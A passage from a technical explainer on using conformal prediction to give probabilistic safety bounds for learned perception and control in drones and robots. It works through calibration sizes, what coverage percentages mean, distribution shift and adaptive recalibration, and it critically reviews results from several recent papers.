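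The proof uses exchangeability, which means that reordering the 99 recorded flights and the next one would not change their joint distribution. If all 100 flights are sorted by their largest errors, the new flight is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. Its largest error exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The formula contains $n+1$ because the new flight is counted along with the $n$ recorded ones.

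This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, the size of the network or the physics of the wind. Even a badly trained network gets a valid bound, although it will be large. However, the 95% coverage is an average over random calibration sets. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) points out that the actual coverage from one small calibration set may differ from the nominal level.

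### The smallest useful calibration set

The position in step 4 cannot be higher than $n$, because the list has only $n$ scores. Rearranging $(1-\alpha)(n+1) \le n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A finite 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 flights, a 99% bound needs 99, and a 99.9% bound needs 999. With 98 flights and $\alpha = 0.01$, the formula requires the 99th score, but there are only 98, so the only valid bound is infinite.

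With exactly 99 flights, the 99% bound for the wall drone is the largest recorded error, 0.26 m. This bound is valid but fragile, since a single freak gust during the calibration flights would have raised it. With 999 flights, the engineer would use the 990th-smallest score, and the errors on the nine worse flights would not affect the bound, however large they were. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise notes that its own guarantee holds for any number of recordings, but that fewer recordings generally give a coarser and often more conservative bound.

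The formula also limits what conformal prediction can do for rare failures. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million per flight would require recording 999,999 flights. Extreme value theory can reach such levels with fewer flights, but only by extrapolating.

### What to score

The bound covers whatever the score measures, which need not be a distance. Dong and colleagues simulated a vehicle that fits an ellipse around the noisy sensor readings of each obstacle. Their score is how much the ellipse has to grow to contain all the obstacle's true points. The vehicle then enlarges every new ellipse by the calibrated value, which serves as a safety factor.

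For a tube, the natural score is the largest error in a flight, so each flight is a single case. Readings a tenth of a second apart are closely related, but the calibration only requires the flights to be exchangeable with each other. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a study of power grids, gives another reason to score the maximum. Its controller selects the instants at which it relies on the bound, and a bound calibrated for one fixed instant could fail at exactly those instants.

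The alternative is to calibrate a separate bound for every time step and divide the permitted failure probability among them. This takes far more data. A 20-second flight with ten steps a second has 200 steps, so a 95% bound for the whole flight allows each step a failure probability of only 0.025%, and the minimum number of calibration flights rises from 19 to 3,999. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes this division as the naive approach and gets tighter bounds by using one score per trajectory.

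### Calibrating the parts or the whole flight

With the approach of the previous sections, an engineer calibrates the camera error and the disturbance separately, then calculates the tube from the two bounds. Suppose the largest camera error in the 99 flights was 0.15 m and the largest drift was 0.3 m/s. Each is then a 99% bound, and both hold together with a probability of at least 98%. The tube calculated from them gives a tracking error bound of 0.30 m.

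Scoring the tracking error directly gives a smaller 98% bound of 0.23 m, which is the 98th smallest tracking error from the same flights. The calculated bound is larger because it allows for the worst combination of the two errors, which did not occur in any recorded flight.

In return, the separate limits remain useful when the design changes. If the engineer raises the gain from 2 to 4, they can calculate a new bound of 0.225 m (ignoring camera delay) without another flight. The 0.23 m bound from whole flights applies only to a drone with a gain of 2 on one stretch of wall, so the engineer has to fly another calibration set after changing the gain, route or payload.

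Separate limits also depend partly on the controller. The camera error depends on the drone's position and tilt, and a new controller may take the drone to positions and angles that the old one did not reach. The limits carry over only as far as the new flights resemble the recorded ones in position and tilt.

When a network turns images into motor commands, an engineer may be able to score only whole flights. If the drone has no timed path to follow, the score can be how close it came to an obstacle. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores whole runs of neural-network controllers, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. The score is the total amount by which the run violated the requirements, or zero if it met them all. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies conformal calibration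 to a network that predicts the chance that an image-driven controller will stay safe. The method requires no model of the vehicle's motion or camera.

But the guarantee covers only that controller on that distribution of missions. The 99 flights past the brick wall give no information about the window at the 20 m mark, and an engineer who hasn't examined the network has no basis for guessing what will happen there.

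### A learned motion predictor calibrated in one piece

Engineers can also calibrate a chain of learned components as a whole, without running the final controller. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a parking system that predicts a vehicle's motion over the next five or six seconds from three overhead images and a list of candidate commands. One network compresses the images, another predicts how the compressed images will change, and a third converts the result into motion. Separate bounds for the three networks would be hard to combine, so the team scores only the final prediction. Each held-out drive's score is its largest error over all coordinates and times.

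Prediction errors grow with time, so this maximum would nearly always come from the last moment, and the tube would be as wide at the start as at the end. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dividing each error by the largest error at the same moment in the training data. Multiplying the calibrated score by these largest errors then gives a tube that widens over time. With 1,000 drives and $\alpha = 0.05$, the calibrated score is the 951st smallest.

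The planner accepts a maneuver only if the whole tube is clear of obstacles and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. In 288 simulated parking attempts with cars and a tractor-trailer, no vehicle hit anything, left the area or jackknifed. When the team removed the calibrated margin and checked only the predicted path, violations occurred in two of the three settings. Success with the trailer also fell from 82% to 73%, so in this case the more conservative check did not reduce parking success.

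The 95% guarantee does not explain this record. It applies to one plan carried out without changes, but the planner revised its plan every 0.2 seconds. It also leaves out errors in the learned obstacle map. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee requires the chosen plan to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the calibration drives used commands recorded from experts and existing controllers, while the planner searches for its own. The 288 attempts are good evidence that the margin helps in this simulator. If they are independent, they are enough on their own to put the rate of violations below about 1% with 95% confidence.

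### Early uses for a single source of error

In 2023, Yang, Pappas and colleagues described their paper, *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, as the first to use conformal bounds in a controller that relies on learned perception. They simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A network trained on 400,000 examples estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser distance readings, to which the simulator added strongly skewed noise.

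The noise can affect the network differently in different parts of the corridor, so Yang and colleagues calibrated the error at each point of a grid of states, took the largest of the resulting bounds and added a margin for the states in between. With 12,500 calibration readings and a target of 75%, the bound was 0.34. During driving, 75% of the errors were below 0.32, so the bound was valid and only slightly loose. A controller that allowed for the bound kept the car off the walls in 93% of runs, compared with 16% for the same kind of controller without it. The 93% does not follow from the theory, because the 75% target applies to the short interval between two control updates, not to a whole run.

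The ranking argument works for the disturbance too. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) takes a limit on each component of the disturbance as given and calculates a tube that contains the tracking error for every disturbance within those limits. An engineer still has to find the limits. Suppose the engineer uses the largest value of one component in 10 calibration flights. If the flights are exchangeable, that limit covers the next flight with a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%. If eight further flights all stay within the limit, the result is consistent with that figure, but eight flights are too few to support a much higher one, even if they contain thousands of readings.

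### Refueling behind a tanker

The difference between counting readings and counting flights also matters in an experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A simulated fighter has to steer a probe into a basket 1.1 m wide, which a tanker trails on a hose. A network finds the center of the basket and four points on its rim in the camera image. An estimator then combines the basket's position with satellite positioning and the fighter's instruments.

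Jang and colleagues calibrated the bound on data from seven simulated approaches. They took a random tenth of the readings from the last metre before contact, which gave 481 estimation errors. They scored each error relative to the usual spread of errors in its direction, so the bound is an ellipsoid. For a target of 90%, the 434th smallest score sets the ellipsoid's size. A box around the ellipsoid extends 0.08 m along the direction of flight, 0.12 m sideways and 0.09 m vertically. On one further flight, the errors for 716 of 790 readings (90.6%) fell within the bound.

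The close match with 90% is weaker evidence than it appears. Errors within one approach share causes, such as the angle of view and the swing of the basket, so 481 readings from seven approaches contain much less information than 481 separate approaches would. If each approach counts as one case, seven of them support a finite bound for at most 7/8 of new approaches, or 87.5%. The flight used for the check is also only one case. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable, because readings from one run depend on each other and a different controller flew the calibration runs. They argue that drawing readings at random weakens the dependence. Random drawing does space the readings out, but they still come from the same seven approaches.

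The planner then subtracts the calibrated margin for estimation error from the 0.39 m miss it can tolerate in each direction. It also subtracts a margin for the scatter in the motion of the fighter and the basket. This second margin comes from a statistical model of that motion rather than from conformal prediction. The planned path must therefore end within 3 mm of the center sideways and 29 mm vertically. Jang and colleagues flew 50 approaches with each of four versions, using the same starting offsets and basket disturbances for each version. A crossing counted as centered if the probe passed within 0.30 m of the center of the basket.

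| Margins in the planner | Centered crossings | Median miss | Mean sideways offset | Typical roll command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 50 | 0.231 m | −0.180 m | 0.22° |
| Estimation error | 38 of 50 | 0.230 m | −0.141 m | 0.25° |
| Motion | 43 of 50 | 0.176 m | −0.042 m | 0.33° |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 0.175 m | 0.014 m | 0.48° |

Most of the improvement came from the margin for motion. The conformal margin added four centered crossings when used alone and two when combined with the motion margin, and differences of that size could be due to chance. Part of the gain probably also came from correcting a sideways offset. Without margins, the fighter passed the basket 18 cm to one side on average, and a smaller target forces the planner to correct such an offset whether or not the margins are the right size. The correction more than doubled the fighter's roll commands. The experiment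 shows that margins of this kind can improve an approach, but it does not test the 90% figure.

### A drone calibrated in a learned simulator

Calibration flights take time and sometimes destroy a drone, which are reasons to simulate them. Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, simulated them for a small drone with flapping wings, whose aerodynamics are hard to model. One network converts the drone's position and orientation into 16 numbers that change over time according to a nearly linear equation, and a second network converts them back. This setup, called a Koopman model, lets the engineer use a simple linear controller.

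The model has two sources of error, and Hirano and Tsukamoto calibrate each with conformal prediction. One is the departure from the linear equation in a single step. The other is the round-trip error, the difference between the original state and the state that comes back after both conversions. They then calculate the tracking error from the two limits. If the controller shrinks the error by a factor $\gamma$ in each step, and the equation is wrong by at most $q$ in each step, the errors add up to at most

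$$q + \gamma q + \gamma^2 q + \dots = \frac{q}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the step-by-step version of the wall drone's wind term $\bar w/k$. With their value of $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant error builds up to ten times its one-step size, though an extra term in their full controller counteracts part of this. To cover a flight of $K$ steps, they allow each step a failure probability of $\alpha/K$.

Hirano and Tsukamoto took their calibration data from a learned simulator rather than from the drone itself. To build the simulator, they recorded the drone flying circles of 0.5 m radius under the manufacturer's controller and trained another network to imitate its motion. They then flew their own controller in the simulator and calibrated on the results, which gave limits of 0.1365 for the linear equation and 0.4691 for the round trip. Finally, they flew the real drone around circles of the same radius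 in several planes, and its tracking error stayed below the calculated bound throughout.

The ranking argument applies only to new flights in the learned simulator, because those are the flights that the calibration set resembles. If the simulator is wrong about the drone, for instance about the wake of its wings near the floor, the calibrated limits do not account for that error. The Koopman model could even have the same error, since both networks learned from recordings of the same drone. The real flights are therefore a separate test. They did not refute the bound, but a few successful circles cannot establish a coverage of 95% or any other figure. Calibrating a 95% bound directly would require at least 19 flights of the real drone under the new controller.

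The bound may also have been easy to satisfy. The round-trip error enters the calculation twice and contributes 0.94 on its own. That is a large allowance for a drone on a circle of 0.5 m radius, although it is not a distance in metres because the state mixes position with orientation. The test also does not measure how tight the bound is, since a bound twice as large would have passed.

In the same paper, a simulated car with an ordinary linear controller failed every time, even though the controller was stable in theory. It failed because the controller commanded turns faster than the steering allowed, and the error grew without limit. Conformal prediction can bound how wrong the model is, but the calculation that follows still assumes that the vehicle can carry out its commands. Hirano and Tsukamoto restrict their guarantee to conditions like those in the calibration data, and say that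 large disturbances and worn hardware could invalidate it.

### Recalibrating every tenth of a second

Calibration data recorded before a flight cannot reflect the wind during it, so *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) recalibrates the bound during the flight. In the experiment, a 38 g Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.62 m/s wind from three fans. A network learned the disturbance from the latest flight data. A safety controller changed the planned command only as much as needed to keep the drone at least 1 m from the center of each obstacle for any disturbance within a bound around the network's prediction. The target coverage for this bound was 90%.

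The bound is based on at most 120 recent prediction errors, which cover about one second of the drone's flight, and a computer on the ground updates it ten times a second. Each error has a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with age, and the next, unknown error is treated as infinite and given a weight of 1. The bound is the smallest value for which errors no larger than it make up at least 90% of the total weight. It is finite only if the recorded errors have a combined weight of at least 9, just as an ordinary 90% bound needs at least 9 cases.

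Weighting lets the bound adapt to a changing wind within about a second, but the ranking argument still does not hold, because one second of flight may contain a single gust and the next gust may not resemble it. The errors are also approximate, because Pan and colleagues estimate the true disturbance from changes in the drone's velocity. They derive a stricter bound that avoids this approximation, but in simulation it kept the drone much farther from the obstacles than necessary, and they did not use it in the fan wind.

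The table gives averages over five flights with each controller. The clearance is the distance beyond the required 1 m.

| Controller | Time spent too close | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Simple adaptive model, two versions | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Network, started after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Network, started after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
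| Network trained beforehand | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Network trained beforehand in two stages | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The conformal bound let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case controller, without the constant violations of the simple adaptive models. But every version with a network broke the safety distance at times, and the worst-case controller did so least. In the version that started after 4 seconds, the drone's closest approach was on average about 12 cm inside the safety distance. For a drone passing a real wall, the size of that intrusion matters more than the 1.43%.

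These percentages do not measure the bound's coverage. A prediction error larger than the bound is harmless when the drone is far from an obstacle or the wind pushes it away from one, so the drone can be too close 1% of the time even if the bound fails much more often. Pan and colleagues measured coverage only in simulation, where they knew the true disturbance, and with a target of 60%. The version that learned in flight reached between 57% and 67%, depending on the disturbance and the number of obstacles. Its coverage started below the target and settled near it after about ten seconds of data. They do not report coverage for the flights in the fan wind, where the target was 90%.

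## What the stated probability covers and when it stops holding

A calibrated limit, such as 0.15 m for the camera error, is one part of a longer argument that the vehicle will not hit anything. For the drone beside the wall, the argument has four premises:

1. The recorded flights represent the flights to come.
2. On the next flight, the camera error stays within 0.15 m and the drift within 0.3 m/s.
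3. While both limits hold, the drone stays within 0.30 m of its line.
4. A drone within 0.30 m of its line does not touch anything.

The second premise holds with a probability of at least 98%, as calculated earlier. If the other premises are true, the flight is safe with at least that probability. The 98% does not include the chance that any of them is false, so an engineer who puts that chance at 10% can claim only that the flight is safe with a probability of at least 88%.

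### Obstacles, commands and constants

The premise about obstacles depends on a map. The drone's line keeps 0.8 m from the wall, but an unmapped drainpipe that sticks out 0.6 m leaves only 0.2 m. Research papers often assume this problem does not arise. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, assume that their robot correctly identifies and locates every obstacle in view, and they note that there may be others in areas it has not yet observed.

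The vehicle also needs a command that keeps it clear of obstacles. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* describes a safety filter that changes the planned command only as much as needed to avoid obstacles enlarged to account for estimation error. A larger error bound makes these obstacles larger, so a safe command exists in fewer states. In the other states, the filter may have no solution. An engineer can relax the constraint so that the filter always returns a command, but the guarantee no longer applies once that command violates the original constraint.

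The tube calculation also requires the vehicle to stay in the trusted domain and the constants to be correct. In trials by Chou and colleagues, the vehicle left its tube about half the time when the planner didn't check that it stayed in the domain. The constants are easy to get wrong, even in a simulation. The filter study calibrates the estimation error only at sampling instants 0.02 seconds apart and assumes that it changes by at most 0.0146 per second in between. But the simulated disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second in each direction, about seven times the assumed limit. This mistake is harmless here because, even at the correct rate, the error grows by less than 0.01 between samples, compared with a calibrated bound of 0.074. With samples half a second apart, the mistake would have invalidated the result.

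### Four meanings of "99%"

The probability enters through the limits on the camera error and the drift, and papers attach it to at least four different things.

It may apply to a single instant. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, turn each camera-based estimate into an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. That probability is for one state, whereas a car that has to stay in its lane needs the ellipsoid to be right at every state along the road. Suppose the wall drone's limits hold with probability 99% at each check, and a flight includes 1,000 checks. If the checks were independent, the limits would hold throughout with probability

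$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or on about one flight in 23,000. Real errors last longer than one check, so violations come in clusters and more flights escape them altogether. But an engineer who doesn't know how the errors cluster can't guarantee anything about a whole flight, since an average of ten violations per flight is enough to spoil every one.

The usual fix is a union bound, which divides the allowed failure probability among the checks, as described earlier. It holds however the checks depend on each other. For all 1,000 checks in a flight to hold with 99% probability, each may fail with probability at most 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, so a conformal bound needs at least 99,999 samples for each check.

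Giving each flight a single score avoids dividing the allowed failure probability among its sampling instants. The filter study simulated 500 five-second flights and kept only the largest estimation error from each. The 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742, bounds the error at all 251 sampling instants of a new flight with 95% probability. Dividing the 5% among the instants would have required at least 5,019 flights. For the wall drone, a 99% bound needs 99 flights instead of 99,999.

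Even with a per-flight guarantee, the chance of at least one violation grows with the number of flights. A drone that makes ten inspections a day and exceeds its bound on 1% of them does so about once every ten days. If flights are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without a violation.

In the methods of Knuth and colleagues and Chou and colleagues, the probability applies to estimated constants, such as the largest disturbance or the steepest slope of the learning error. If a tube depends on five constants and each estimate is large enough with probability 99%, all five are large enough with probability at least 95%. The remaining probability, at most 5%, is the chance that at least one estimate is too small, not the share of flights that fail. The worst-case calculation holds on every flight in the trusted domain if all the estimates are large enough. If one is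 too small, the tube might fail once in a thousand flights or on every flight, and more flights do not average out the error.

Finally, the probability may apply to the draw of the calibration set. A conformal guarantee gives only the average coverage over calibration sets. The wall drone's 99% bound of 0.26 m was the largest error in 99 flights. If none of those flights was among the worst 1% of all possible flights, the bound covers less than 99% of new ones. This has a probability of $0.99^{99}$, or 37%. The probability that the bound covers less than 97% is 5%.

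A stricter guarantee separates the two kinds of chance:

$$P_{\text{calibration}}\Big( P\big(\text{error} \le r \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha \Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure rate in operation, and $\delta$ is the chance that the true rate is higher because the calibration set was unlucky. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) obtains this guarantee by calibrating at a smaller failure rate, $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration flights. This method needs many flights when $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the reduced rate is positive only for about 15,000 flights or more. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses exact binomial probabilities instead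 and needs only 299 flights, about three times the 99 required for the average guarantee.

### Safe on average, unsafe in gusts

Suppose a strong gust hits the wall drone on 1.5% of its flights, and the drone leaves its tube on two-thirds of those flights but never in calm air. It then stays inside on 99% of all flights, so a 99% bound is correct. But the bound matters most in strong gusts, and there the drone stays inside only a third of the time. If the operator moves the drone to the corner of the building, where such a gust hits half of all flights, it will leave its tube on a third of its flights there.

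Statisticians call coverage averaged over all flights marginal coverage, and coverage in one particular situation conditional coverage. Engineers would prefer a guarantee for every situation, but Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite calibration set can give one without further assumptions, unless the bound is so large that it includes everything. A compromise is to sort the situations into groups and guarantee coverage within each, but collecting enough data for the rare groups takes many flights. The engineer would have to make about 6,600 flights to collect the 99 gusty ones that a 99% bound requires.

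Marques and Berenson lessen this drawback by using camera images. Their simulated robot drives over normal ground, where its motion model is correct, and over slippery ground, where it moves 1.3 times as far as predicted. A depth camera and a program that labels each pixel produce a flat map of the ground just ahead, which a network compresses to six numbers. A decision tree then groups the recordings by these numbers, the robot's speed and its command, so that the prediction errors within each group are similar. Marques and Berenson use separate recordings to calculate a conformal bound for each group. The robot can therefore apply bounds from icy roads it has driven on to a new icy road, provided that ice is equally slippery everywhere.

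The method was tested on each of four maps after being calibrated only on the other three. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives the range of measured coverage across the four maps.

| Bound on the next position and speed | Calibration data | Normal ground | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | None | 90% | 6% |
| One bound for everything | Same map | 100% | 62–72% |
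| Grouped by location, speed and command | Same map | 91% | 93–94% |
| Grouped by camera view, speed and command | Other maps | 91% | 91–94% |

The single bound's region was typically 40 to 53 times the necessary volume on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. The bounds grouped by camera view were at most 15% larger than the ideal on either surface, although they used no data from the map in question.

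This is good evidence that images can separate easy ground from difficult ground, at least when the labels are perfect. But the guarantee covers a single step of 0.05 seconds. If each step succeeded independently with probability 90%, all twenty steps in one second would succeed with probability 12%. Marques and Berenson plan many steps ahead, but they call this a heuristic and claim no guarantee for it. The approach also works only for hazards that a camera can see. On the wall drone, it could assign a larger position error to the reflective window, but it couldn't account for a gust, which doesn't show up in an image.

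### New flights unlike the recorded ones

Coverage of any kind requires new flights to resemble the recorded ones. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and the most obvious cause is weather. A limit computed from calm-day flights can be wrong by a factor of four in a storm, as the earlier calculation for a 10 m/s wind showed.

A formula limits how much coverage a shift can cost. Jang and colleagues give it in their study of aerial refueling:

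$$P(\text{new case covered}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$$

$Z$ is the list of the $n$ recorded cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same list with the new case and the $i$-th recorded case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change the list's distribution, so the distance between $Z$ and each $Z^i$ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

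Suppose the wall drone moves to a site where 95% of flights are like the recorded ones and 5% meet a kind of storm that never occurred during calibration. Every distance in the sum is then 0.05, and the guarantee falls from 99% to about 94%. If every flight at the new site meets a storm, the distances are 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

The same formula applies to correlated samples. Successive readings from one gust resemble each other, so swapping a reading from the middle of the gust with one from a later flight leaves both readings unlike their neighbors. The distance can therefore be large even if the weather has not changed. Whole flights can also be correlated, for example when they take place on the same afternoon.

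Jang and colleagues note that the right-hand side cannot be computed in practice. In the example, the 5% was an assumption. To measure it, the engineer would need to know how often each kind of flight occurs at the new site, including kinds nobody has recorded, and with that knowledge, recalibrating would be better than applying a correction. Harmless differences also increase the distance. If each record includes the drone's location, moving to a new address makes every distance 1, even if the errors stay the same. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how coverage degrades than for setting a number.

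### A bound that changes its own data

Changing a vehicle's path in response to its error bound can cause a distribution shift. Suppose the engineer calibrates the camera with the drone 0.8 m from the wall, finds that the tube is wider than expected, and moves the planned path out to 1.2 m to make room for it. The bricks look smaller from there, the position error grows, and the calibrated limit no longer applies.

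In an extreme case, a calibrated margin makes a safe vehicle unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle's position $x$ must stay at or above zero. The model predicts $\dot{x} = u$, but the true motion is $\dot{x} = -(1+x)\,u$, so every command moves the vehicle the wrong way. In the calibration runs, the vehicle starts between 0 and 1 with a constant command of −0.3, so it moves away from zero and every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error is about 1.34.

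A safety filter with that margin requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$. According to the model, this pushes the vehicle away from the boundary. In every run, however, it drives the vehicle across the boundary, and the model error exceeds its bound. The example is contrived, and an engineer would probably notice a model error more than four times as large as the command. But it shows that no general theorem can guarantee that a margin calibrated under one controller is safe to use in another. Cherenson and Panagou draw the same conclusion for teams of robots, whose margins generally cannot be calibrated once before deployment because each robot's errors also depend on how the others respond.

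Recalibrating after each change does not solve the problem, because the new bound changes the behavior again. Both studies by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the next change before making it. If $q$ is the bound that the engineer measures under the current controller and $r_{\text{old}}$ is the margin that this controller uses, the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

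where $\kappa$ is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the margin. With a margin of 0.30 m, a measured bound of 0.20 m and $\kappa = 0.25$, the smallest valid choice is 0.22 m. The engineer flies with that margin, measures again and repeats. Their proof that the margin settles down requires $\kappa$ to be less than 1/3.

In the 2025 study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated car drives near a pedestrian who steps away from it. The planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight on and allows for deviations within a radius, with a target coverage of 90%. When recalibration accounted for the pedestrian's reaction to changes in the car's driving, the radius shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. Plain recalibration began with the same radius, which kept the car far enough away that the pedestrian hardly reacted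 and the measured deviations were small. The car then drove closer, the pedestrian stepped further aside, and coverage fell to nearly zero before recovering in later rounds.

In the 2026 study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, again with a 90% target. A bound calibrated only once covered 66.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for plain recalibration and 99.8% for the method with the allowance. However, the robot avoided every obstacle under all three methods. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among five others, every version also avoided collisions, because the other aircraft had learned to keep clear. The evidence that the allowance protects coverage is therefore strong, but the evidence that it prevents collisions comes mostly from the constructed example.

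The allowance depends on $\kappa$, which is hard to find. Its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the flight, because the proof uses only how fast two trajectories could separate and does not account for a good controller pulling them together. The wall drone halves its displacement every 0.35 seconds, yet the proof would still allow differences to grow by a factor of $\exp(2t)$, or nearly 500 million over ten seconds. An engineer can estimate a smaller value from data, but this adds another constant that could be wrong. The quadcopter simulation used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is outside the range for which the proof guarantees convergence, although the margin did shrink from 8 m to about 1 m. The chance of a bad calibration set also adds up across rounds, so with $\delta = 0.05$ per round, the union bound gives no guarantee that all the calibration sets in 20 rounds were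 good.

### Adjusting to new surroundings

When the surroundings change for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, a designer can enlarge the bound enough to cover every distribution within some distance of the recorded one. This method is called robust conformal prediction, and the difficulty is choosing the distance. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Environments Shift* that nobody can know the distance without prior knowledge. A distance large enough for any weather would make the bound too large to use.

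One method keeps the calibration data close to the conditions the car meets by measuring those conditions first. In simulation, the car shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles. It observes how fast they move sideways, and a generative model then produces 500 to 1,000 synthetic prediction errors typical of that speed. The car calibrates on these and adds a correction for the gap between synthetic and real errors. The model was trained on five of ten traffic environments, and the method was tested on all ten. Two versions of the correction kept coverage at the 90% target and avoided nearly all collisions in every environment. When the car followed its first plan to the end, a bound calibrated on a single set of recordings often failed, and one calibrated on synthetic errors without the correction sometimes failed.

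Replanning at every step prevented many of those collisions even where coverage was poor, because the car could use new observations to correct a bad prediction. Generating the samples kept each planning step under half a second, but the simulated car moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so the method may still be too slow to replan at every step. To estimate the size of the correction, Rahaman and colleagues also need some data from the new conditions or similar ones. Four of the five unfamiliar environments lay between ones the model had trained on, so the test mainly measured interpolation. For a drone, the equivalent would be measuring the wind and using data from slightly weaker and slightly stronger winds.

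Adaptive conformal prediction needs no estimate of the shift. It adjusts the bound during operation according to whether the last one held. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use the rule

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \eta\,(\alpha - e_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $\alpha_k$ is the rate used to set the bound at step $k$, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when there is one miss for every 19 successes.

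The resulting guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses, but it limits only the long-run average miss rate. Over $K$ steps, the share of misses is at most $\alpha + (\alpha_0 + \eta)/(K\eta)$. For 1,000 steps starting from $\alpha_0 = 0.05$, this is 5.6%, or 56 misses. Nearly all of them could occur in the same gust, after a long calm in which the rule had steadily narrowed the bound. After enough misses, $\alpha_k$ drops to zero and the guarantee requires an infinite bound, which leaves the planner with no safe path. The guarantee therefore suits a delivery robot that can tolerate brushing against a hedge now and then, but is a poor fit for a drone that a single long excursion can destroy.

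Zhou and colleagues tested a wheeled robot and a quadcopter in simulation, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. Without an allowance for the noise, the robot never finished safely and the quadcopter finished safely in 40 to 45% of runs. Both adaptive versions finished safely in every run, and the new one, which sets the upper and lower limits separately, passed closer to the obstacle. But these tests hardly examine adaptation, because the noise described as time-varying comes from one of two distributions, chosen at random at every step. That is the same as drawing from one fixed mixture, so the distribution never shifts.

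### Research levels and airliner standards

The experiments in this section used target probabilities of 90 or 95%, and Knuth and colleagues used 99% for their disturbance limit. Aviation authorities set targets with much lower failure probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers the systems of large passenger and cargo airplanes. A failure that would probably destroy the airplane and kill several people must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit for hazardous failures, the next category down, is one in ten million.

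A drone that violates its bound on 1% of its 20-minute flights does so about 0.03 times per hour, which is 30 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody requires a small drone beside a wall to meet the standard for an airliner, and leaving a tube is not the same as crashing. The wall drone still has 0.50 m to spare when it reaches the edge of its tube. The 95% in RNAV 1 is similarly modest because an aircraft that strays more than a mile from its route does not usually hit anything. However, none of the studies here measures how often a violation leads to a crash, which an authority would ask for.

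Collecting enough calibration data for a conformal bound of one in a billion is impractical, because it would take 999,999,999 flights, or about 114,000 years of flying if each lasts an hour. Aircraft designers reach such figures by combining systems that fail independently, rather than by testing whole aircraft. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Similarly, a monitor that misses one violation in a thousand could reduce the wall drone's undetected violations from 1% of flights to 0.001%. This calculation requires the monitor's failures to be independent of the camera's, but low sun that causes the perception module to fail may also cause errors in a monitor that uses the same images.

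## Detecting in operation that a bound has been violated

A monitor has only the vehicle's own sensors, which can detect some violations much better than others. If the wind disturbance on the drone beside the wall exceeds its limit of 0.3 m/s, the drone's motion differs from what its commands should produce. A camera error above 0.15 m is harder to detect because the drone has no true position to compare the estimate with.

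### Comparing predicted with measured motion

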